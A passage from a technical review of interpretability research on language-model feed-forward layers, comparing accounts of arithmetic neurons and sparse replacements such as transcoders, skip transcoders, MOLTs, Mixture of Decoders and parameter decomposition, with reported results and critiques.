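Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. "The first number is even" is exactly a wave with period 2, and "the last digit is near 3" is close to a wave with period 10. The rule for results between 150 and 180 is harder to describe as a wave, because a wave with period 100 that peaks there also peaks between 50 and 80, although a linear term could suppress one of the peaks. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that a model might combine the clock algorithm with other methods.

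The accounts differ on whether the neurons work independently. If each neuron separately raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, these contributions can be added up in any arrangement, but if the neurons compute an angle together, their phases have to be coordinated, as in the integral.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that neurons coordinate. It identifies 28 neurons, 0.2% of layer 18 in Llama 3.1 8B, that are central to addition. Removing them reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 add vectors that point in different directions, and the sum of these vectors points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

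Some of these neurons look like rules when viewed individually. On questions about hours, one neuron's gate row responds to hours that are multiples of five, and its up row responds when the number to add is one more than a multiple of five, so multiplying gate by up detects the combination. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each row responds to one of the two inputs in this way on questions about hours, days or months, but in plain addition both rows respond to both numbers. For the two neurons with period 2, the accounts are practically the same. Removing these two neurons made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer, so that it answered with an odd number instead of an even one, or the reverse.

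The groups favour the trigonometric account for this layer, although Feucht and colleagues did not replace the neurons with formulas either. The account may not hold for other models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on addition from scratch can learn several strategies when each number is a single token, and that their representations depend on the optimiser.

### What arithmetic has that ordinary text lacks

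In all these tasks, researchers knew the correct function before they looked at the weights. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could guess that the scores depend on a + b − c and check the guess. Researchers have no such function to start from for most of what a layer does with ordinary text. Knowing the function also doesn't reveal how the model computes it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama, when asked for the month six months after August, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on a circle of 12 months. When they copied the representation of 14 from such a question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14.

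Arithmetic also has few input variables. The layer that Yip and colleagues studied takes vectors with 128 entries, but in use it receives only 1,770 different vectors, one for each pair of numbers regardless of order. The formula does not describe what the layer would do with any other vector. Researchers can run every case and plot a neuron's activation on a grid with one number on each axis. In a language model, the input also depends on the preceding text, so a similar grid would need far more than two axes.

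Modular addition also has an exact symmetry, since the answer stays the same if a rises by 1 and b falls by 1. Raising a by 1 rotates every circle by a fixed angle, so sines and cosines are natural variables. Ordinary addition has the same symmetry but does not wrap around, since 99 + 1 does not return to 0, and the formulas for language models are less complete. The weaker symmetry may not be the reason, because these models are also much larger and do many other things. For words, no comparable operation shifts all of them by one step and leaves the task unchanged.

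## Learned replacements made of sparse parts

Nobody has found a short formula for what a layer does with ordinary text. One alternative is to replace the layer with a very long sum of simple terms, only a few of which are active on any input. The sum usually has many more weights than the layer, but a person only has to read the active terms to follow the output for one input. This helps if the reader can say when each term is active and what it adds to the output.

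### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

The key-value form of the layer is already a sum with one term per neuron, but many neurons are active on a typical input, and many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

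Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 2 in texts about law, b is 2 in texts about cooking, and both are otherwise 0. The neuron responds to both topics. If the topics never occur together, it can be replaced by two units that compute ReLU(a − 1) and ReLU(b − 1) and use the same output vector, without changing the layer's output. Each unit responds to only one topic, so a wider layer can be easier to interpret than a narrow one.

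Shabalin (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many units of trained replacement layers are near copies of single neurons (see the next section), so the case against neurons may be overstated.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide layer with few active units, trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. Others had proposed the idea, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore it in detail. Their transcoder has the form of a classic ReLU layer:

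z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

Researchers call the hidden units features. Each has a row of W_enc, which determines when it is active, and a column of W_dec, which it adds to the output. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

‖FF(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The penalty λ keeps most features at zero. If a feature with activation z and an output column of length 1 should contribute the amount a, its share of the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Contributions below λ/2 therefore become zero, and all others come out too small by λ/2. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

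A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's output, by contrast, is not given the layer's input, so it cannot show how the layer computes that output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares it with a transcoder on a model whose feed-forward output is by design a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its output columns were about 53% more similar to the true vectors. This test favours transcoders, because the layer it uses has the same form as a transcoder.

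Dunefsky and two co-authors trained transcoders for GPT-2 small and for Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. With equal numbers of active features, the transcoders raised the model's loss no more than autoencoders did. They also read the top examples for 50 random features of each kind, without knowing which kind they were reading. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, so the two kinds were about equally readable.

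The main benefit is that transcoders make the connections between layers explicit. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, feature i in an early layer contributes

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the value that enters feature j in a later layer, where dᵢ is feature i's output column and eⱼ is feature j's input row. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed, so one can calculate it from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to guess, without reading any of the texts, that a feature in GPT-2 small responds to semicolons between citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The texts confirmed the guess.

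They also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. When they kept only the most variable transcoder features or neurons in layer 10, a handful of features preserved most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do as well. But the full transcoder didn't match the original layer, and adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance.

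### An added linear path

With a fixed set of active features, a transcoder is an affine map, like a ReLU layer inside one of its regions. Its matrix is the sum of dᵢeᵢᵀ over the active features, so its rank is at most the number of active features. With 32 active features, the output can respond to changes in at most 32 input directions, far fewer than in the original layer.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, removed this limit with the skip transcoder, which adds a single matrix that is active on every input:

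f(x) = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + W_skip · x + b_dec

They had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested whether the explanation was enough to tell correctly highlighted text from incorrectly highlighted text. The table shows the average accuracy and the percentage increase in loss from installing each replacement, with 32 active features.

| Model | Accuracy, autoencoder | Accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
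|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

An ordinary transcoder for Pythia-160M reached 85.4% accuracy, but it raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the autoencoder did. The claim in the title therefore holds for how easy the features are to explain, but the advantage in loss depends on the linear path.

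At a loss of about 3, a 0.73% rise in loss increases perplexity by roughly 2%. Balogh's single matrices raised perplexity by at least 8.6% in the same model. The texts and layers may differ, but the gap suggests that the sparse features capture a good deal that a linear map misses. The linear path is itself hard to interpret, because W_skip has an unlabeled coefficient for every pair of input and output entries. Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work.

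### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features produced one particular output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible next tokens, and error terms for what the features don't reproduce. Its edges are contributions like zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ). To make these contributions linear, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights and the normalisation fixed, much as Golden did.

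In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from one layer but adds to the reconstructed outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs of how features influence one another. In one example, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. But its reconstruction of a layer's output also depends on the inputs to earlier layers, so unlike an ordinary transcoder, it doesn't describe the layer as a function of that layer's own input.

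Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active, had an error of 21.7%. When the researchers replaced every feed-forward layer of the 18-layer model at once, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of prompts. They had selected prompts on which the model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

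For the graph of a single prompt, the researchers add the error terms back, which guarantees that the output matches the model's exactly. As with Golden's matrices, this match is not evidence about the mechanism. Better evidence comes from changing features inside the model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. In a more demanding test, they changed the activations and compared the resulting changes in the model and its replacement. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers.

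Connections that hold for all texts were harder to interpret than these graphs. Many of the largest products dᵢ · eⱼ link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out such connections for addition by keeping only features active on addition problems, but they found most other connections that hold for all texts difficult to understand.

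### Features that store single sums

Addition also exposed a weakness of transcoders. For the prompt "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph contained a feature for sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, which made answers ending in 5 more likely. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would be expected if it had added 6 and 6.

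Such features act like entries in a lookup table, and the form of a transcoder makes them hard to avoid. Suppose the value that enters a feature is h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c, with separate contributions from the two numbers. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one of the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active on a wrong sum. A general feature for a sum therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

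Classic neurons have the same limitation, but gated ones do not. With a ReLU gate, the following values are possible.

| Sum | Gate value | Up value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 + 4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The gate and up values each satisfy the equation above, but the neuron is active on exactly the two sums that equal 5. So a transcoder without gates may need several features to imitate one neuron of a modern layer.

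Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into tiny pieces. They regard the lookup table as accurate in a sense, but inefficient and missing the geometric structure behind the sums. They expect that capturing everything a model does would take an astronomical number of features. The features also often become too narrow for other purposes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

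### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, proposed terms that each apply a matrix to the input, where a transcoder feature adds a fixed vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as a shift from features to operations such as "add 3". The replacement, which they call a MOLT, is

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) · UₜVₜx

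The activation function φ is zero for most transforms on any input. The vector eₜ and the threshold bₜ determine when transform t is active, and the matrix UₜVₜ determines what it does. Training minimises the error in the layer's output plus a penalty on the product of each transform's activation and the size of its matrix.

Such a term could, for example, add last digits by rotating them around a circle. If the digit n lies at 36n degrees, adding 9 is a rotation by 324 degrees. It moves 6 from 216 degrees to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of 5. The rotation is the same for all ten digits, so one transform that is active when the other number ends in 9 could replace ten lookup features. Ten such transforms could cover all 100 pairs of digits.

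Full matrices would take too many weights, so UₜVₜ has a limited rank. The best results came from mixing ranks, with two transforms of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. Each set of 31 transforms has about as many weights as 2,575 transcoder features.

The researchers trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in runs of matching size. At the same number of active terms, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute (32 times as many weights and 32 times as many training steps). The largest transcoders had about 10 million features.

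However, this comparison counts a transform and a feature as one term each. Even a transform of rank 32 has more than 32 times as many weights as a feature, and one of rank 512 has more than 512 times as many. With equal numbers of active terms, a MOLT therefore uses at least 32 times as many weights on each input. The result shows that MOLTs need much less training for the same accuracy, but a person who wants to know what the active terms do must examine many more weights.

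Comparing Jacobians gives better evidence that the transforms follow the layer's computation. Lindsey and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the replacement's Jacobian and the layer's, which tests whether the two respond alike to very small changes in the input. In the 18-layer model, the MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders with the same number of active terms. As the transcoders grew, their reconstructions improved but their Jacobian scores seemed to fall. The MOLTs' scores were more stable.

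Part of the explanation is that MOLTs do not have the limit on rank described above. Lindsey and colleagues report scores for ordinary transcoders but not for skip transcoders, which also lack this limit and would have been a useful third method to compare.

### Which transforms made sense

When a transform was active was about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature. One high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It was harder to determine what the transforms did. The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream before and after the layer, then listed the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly. These lists were hard to interpret, probably because they included many connections that never matter in practice.

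Attribution graphs gave better results, and some transforms performed recognisable operations on particular prompts. But many connections ran through transforms for common words such as "is" or "Assistant", and the role of these transforms was unclear. Other transforms were redundant. For example, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, so the transform added nothing to the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues call the work preliminary and don't claim that MOLTs are better than transcoders in every respect.

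### Mixture of Decoders

At about the same time, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar replacement, the Mixture of Decoders:

f(x) = Σₙ aₙ(x) · Wₙz(x)

Here z(x) has as many hidden units as the original layer, and only k of the coefficients aₙ(x) are nonzero. For a gated layer, these units are gated. The matrices Wₙ, called experts, can have full rank because they share most of their weights. Each one is a common matrix D with its rows rescaled by a vector cₙ, so Wₙ = diag(cₙ) · D. For Llama 3.2 3B, this allows 86,015 experts in 604 million weights, as many as in a transcoder with 98,304 features. Separate matrices would need about 2.2 trillion weights.

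In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, the Mixture of Decoders preserved the model's loss better than transcoders and skip transcoders at every number of active terms tested. Its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than theirs. Its individual experts predicted properties of a text, such as the topic of a news article, about as well as transcoder features did.

The shared weights make the accuracy less impressive than it sounds. Because every expert contains D, the sum simplifies to

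f(x) = (Σₙ aₙ(x)cₙ) ⊙ D · z(x)

The right-hand factor, D · z(x), is an ordinary dense layer the size of the original. If the other factor were always a vector of ones, the replacement could copy the original layer. Oldfield and colleagues found that one expert became active on all inputs and performed a common transformation, which brings the replacement closer to such a copy. They could also train a slightly less accurate replacement without such an expert, but both versions contain the dense layer.

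An expert's effect is also hard to interpret, although one can describe when the expert is active. Each expert rescales the individual entries of an output vector, and entries of the residual stream have no meaning on their own. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable roles, though nobody has compared the two methods directly.

### Pieces with learned boundaries

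All these replacements divide the input space into pieces, as a ReLU layer does. A piece is the set of inputs on which the same terms are active. In a MOLT, transform t becomes active at the hyperplane eₜ · x = bₜ. In the Mixture of Decoders, the boundaries lie where two experts tie for last place in the top k.

| Description | Function inside a piece |
|---|---|
| ReLU layer | affine |
| Transcoder | affine, with a rank of at most the number of active features |
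| MOLT, if φ is ReLU | quadratic |
| Mixture of Decoders | a linear coefficient times a dense nonlinear layer, summed over experts |

The MOLT is piecewise quadratic, even though each transform UₜVₜ is linear, because the activation eₜ · x − bₜ that multiplies UₜVₜx also depends on x. Holding the activations constant makes the output linear in x but, like freezing the gates, misses part of how the output changes with x.

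The pieces share terms, as the original layer's regions do, so they do not need to be listed separately. The replacements differ from the original layer because few of their terms are active at once and training may find meaningful boundaries, such as the one between Spanish and other text.

### Layers with sparse terms from the start

Training a model with sparse terms from the beginning removes the need for a replacement. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced every feed-forward layer with

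FF(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

where a gating network gives each neuron a score and sets all but the highest scores to zero. The layer has 16 separate groups of neurons and selects eight from each, so 128 neurons are active per token. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, that is about 0.14% of a layer's neurons.

Schug calls the neurons linear because no activation function acts on uᵢ · x or on the scores. But the scores are also linear functions of x, so each active term is a product of two linear functions. With a fixed selection of neurons, the layer is quadratic in x, like the ReLU-gated layer from the section on linear regions. It is in effect a bilinear layer that uses a different small set of neurons for each token.

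Adding an activation function to the neurons made the model worse. The table shows perplexity on held-out text at the largest compute budget.

| Activation function on the neurons | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| SiLU | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

Schug also compared the design with GELU, SwiGLU and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layers at four compute budgets, and it was competitive at all of them. The budgets were small, at most 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Layers that use the same number of operations can also take different amounts of time to train, because current hardware works best with dense matrices.

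The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug treated the list of gating scores for a token as a description of the layer's computation and searched other stories for tokens with similar scores. For "dog", the closest matches included "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse", and for the name "Max" they were mostly other names. For "wore", even the closest matches had quite different scores and unrelated meanings.

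Schug then took prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced their scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the model's prediction only moderately towards the other noun's adjective. The experiments show that the selection of neurons carries information about meaning, but not that this layer is easier to understand than an ordinary one, where similar tokens would probably produce similar activations too. Schug interprets whole sets of neurons by their neighbours and does not name single neurons.

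### Decomposing the weights themselves

The parts of a transcoder or a MOLT do not correspond to anything in particular in the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to edit a model or to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar text. Their method keeps the model's own structure and splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices:

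W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has rank one, so it responds to one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output. Many different sums of such parts give the same W. The method searches for a sum in which, on any token, all but a few parts can be removed without changing the model's output.

An early version from Apollo Research worked on toy networks but needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed separate mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a network that estimates how important each part is on each token, and a test that removes random amounts of the unimportant parts. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the most damaging amounts to remove.

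Testing many combinations prevents the kind of splitting that affects transcoders. Suppose a method split one general part into a hundred narrow copies and used only the copy that suited the current token. The model would work with that copy alone, but the output would be far too large if the test left the other 99 in place. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the method between half and four times the usual number of parts. It always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, while the number of features transcoders used grew almost in proportion to their size.

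The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The main decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which 205 were important for an average token across all 24 matrices, including those in the attention layers. The loss depended strongly on how much of the remainder the researchers removed.

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
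| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important parts, perplexity is at least 26% higher than in the original model. These parts account for most of what the model does, but training reaches this loss after only about an eighth of the full run's compute. The adversary, which searches for harmful combinations of parts to remove, could do much more damage than random removal. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Some combinations of seemingly unimportant parts therefore can't be removed without changing the model's predictions, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

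Replacing all four feed-forward layers with the decomposition raised the loss less than replacing them with transcoders at the same sparsity, whether sparsity was measured in active parts or active weights. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective. The transcoders then did well mainly on the objective they were trained for, while the decomposition performed better on others.

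The decomposition hardly shortens the description of the whole model. Each part takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in a feed-forward matrix, so 10,000 parts take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. The description is much shorter for a single token, whose 205 parts take less than 3% as many numbers as the weights. The decomposition also leaves the nonlinearity in place. A part of the up projection can write to all 3,072 neurons, and GELU then acts on the sum of all active parts, so the layer's output is not simply the sum of the parts' separate effects.

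The researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about when they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. But Vigouroux and Sharkey write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that decomposing large models takes vast amounts of compute. They propose finding only the parts that matter for chosen inputs and having a single large component handle everything else. They used this method on a four-layer language model to extract a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

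## The layer's own neurons as rules

The replacements in the previous section all introduce new units because researchers found a layer's own neurons hard to interpret. Several 2026 papers suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than this implies, at least when strongly active. If so, one could keep the trained weights and describe the layer by stating when each neuron is active and what it adds to the output.

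### The direction a gated neuron responds to

A classic neuron responds to the direction of its row in the up projection. A gated neuron has two rows, but Shabalin and Piotrowski show that it still responds mainly to one direction when it is strongly active. Let g be the gate row's output for an input x, and u the up row's output. The activation is SiLU(g) · u. When g is well above zero, SiLU(g) is close to g and its slope is close to 1, so the gradient of the activation is approximately

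u · (gate row) + g · (up row)

The gradient points along up plus gate when u is about equal to g, and along up minus gate when u is about equal to −g. In the second case the activation is large and negative, so the input that causes it points the opposite way, along gate minus up.

As an example, take a neuron with the gate row (1, 0) and the up row (0, 1). The five inputs in the table all have the same length.

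| Input | Gate value | Up value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.57 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.57 |
| (4.24, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4.24) | 0 | 4.24 | 0 |
| (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 0.43 |

An input along only one of the rows leaves the neuron at zero. At (3, 3), the exact gradient is (3.26, 2.86), less than 4 degrees from the sum of the up and gate rows. Without SiLU, the activation at (−3, −3) would be 9, the same as at (3, 3), but SiLU nearly removes it.

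The approximation is worse when the gate and up values differ a lot. With a gate value of 5 and an up value of 1, the gradient is 33 degrees from the sum of the up and gate vectors. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. The two units add the same column of the down-projection matrix with opposite signs. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, so 20,480 units. Each unit has one input direction and one output direction, like a transcoder feature. This description leaves out weak activations, which are by far the most common.

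### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski made a sparse replacement from the layer's own neurons by keeping only the 32 to 128 most active for each token and setting the others to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this pruned layer had an FVU above 1, which is worse than predicting a constant. They then trained a matrix and a constant to correct the pruned output. Since that output is a sum of down columns, the matrix in effect gives each neuron a new down column and leaves its gate and up rows unchanged.

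With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original, by KL divergence, than with transcoders, but the reconstruction of the layer's output was worse. Adding a second matrix that acts on the layer's input, as in a skip transcoder, lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. In the paper's appendix, this version did better than transcoders on FVU. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

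However, the comparison of KL divergence gives the neurons an advantage, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to lower the KL divergence, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the layer's output. With a similar correction, the transcoders might match the neurons, as they matched the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues once both had the same training objective.

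### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for neurons inside transcoders. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input row is similar to one of a neuron's two directions and its output column is similar to the same neuron's down column. Both cosine similarities must exceed 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

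Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They write that neuron features account for over half of all feature activations in late layers, but the share depends on how it is measured. Averaged over the second half of each model, the share ranged from 14% to 59% and was above half for seven of the 13 transcoders. Measured with the lower threshold in a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model, it ranged from 38% to 83%.

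Neuron features make up a much smaller share of the features than of the activations. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they were 7% of the features in the second half of the model but 53% of the activations, because they are active far more often than other features. They are still more selective than the neurons they copy. In layer 22 of the same model, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

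To see which features depend on chance, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows how many features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had a close match in the other transcoder.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Recurring neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
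| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The transcoders in the table use TopK. Even with a million features, only 2% recurred, and their number was close to the layer's 20,480 signed units. This suggests that neurons are most of what a TopK transcoder can reliably find. The result was different with JumpReLU, which keeps an activation only if it exceeds a trained threshold. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 recurring features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features did not match any neuron. The paper doesn't explain what they are. Most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU.

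In the TopK transcoders, many of the other features also stayed close to their random starting weights. They may have differed between runs because training had barely changed them, rather than because the layer contains nothing else to find.

Neuron features also account for most of the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. In layer 22, the cosine similarity of the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma models, the strongest neurons' cosine similarity with the layer's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders', partly because the neurons' Jacobian consists of terms from the layer's own Jacobian.

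For a causal test, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. In one transcoder, 87 features write in the same directions as these neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match a neuron's output lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Those 24 seem to contribute when the 63 are missing, since removing all 87 lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training.

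### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders represent specific word pairs better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and picked the single unit that best distinguished texts containing each pair from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of pairs when the units came from a transcoder and for 0.0% when they were neurons.

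The advantage was smaller in Qwen 3 4B, where the rate was 21.7% for a transcoder with a special training objective, 2.6% for an ordinary transcoder and 0.6% for neurons. Neurons still distinguished the pairs well, with an average AUC of 0.988, so a neuron can separate a phrase from similar ones even if it responds more strongly to something else. That possibility weakens the evidence from 113 broader classification tasks, on which neurons scored slightly higher than transcoders in all eight models tested.

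Neurons are also harder to interpret outside their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts for each of two units and asked which unit another text belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the texts came from the top of the activation range, but clearly worse with neurons when they came from the whole range.

A transcoder can help when a concept is spread over several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. The first responds to "red" but also to "transparent", the second to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". All three respond to "red", but none responds only to it. A transcoder had features that were most active only on "red". The output column of one such feature had a cosine similarity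 of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' columns, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. A rule for "red" written in terms of neurons would therefore have to mention several of them.

### Neurons that control subject–verb agreement

A circuit is a small part of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the wrong one, and how this difference changed when they set neurons to their average activations.

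Let m be the score difference in the full model, m₀ the difference with all neurons at their averages, and m_C the difference when only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets only the circuit's neurons to their averages. It should be 0, because none of the behaviour should remain without the circuit.

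Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by multiplying the difference in each neuron's activation between the singular and plural sentences by the estimated effect of that activation on the score. They estimated the effect with a gradient that treats normalisation, attention weights and the sigmoid in SiLU as constants, much as Golden's method does. They also halved the gradient wherever two computed values are multiplied, as gate and up values are, because the product would otherwise count twice, as it does in the Jacobian of a ReLU-gated layer.

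About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many features as this method needed neurons. Many earlier comparisons had used the entries of the feed-forward layer's output instead of its neurons, and circuits of output entries were about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons.

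These circuits describe only part of what the layers do with a sentence. The test covers four sentence templates and measures only the choice between two verb forms. The other neurons keep their average activations, which may contain much of what the sentences have in common, and attention runs as usual.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons for that question and hand-picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for capitals. Amplifying, suppressing or reversing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of their 50 questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state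 instead of its capital.

The interventions show that the groups do roughly what their descriptions suggest. But the 23 neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Groups of neurons that recur across texts

Arora and colleagues chose a behaviour and then searched for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started with the neurons instead in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For ten million pieces of text, they found the five neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B that most affected the next-token prediction, then grouped neurons that were important together more often than expected by chance.

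They tested the groups on another ten million texts by setting neurons to zero in some or all of each group's layers. To pass, a group had to meet three conditions.

- Removing the group changes the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing nearly all neurons in the same layers also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Keeping only the group in those layers changes it by at most 0.2.

In the last two tests, they also kept a few neurons that are important on most texts.

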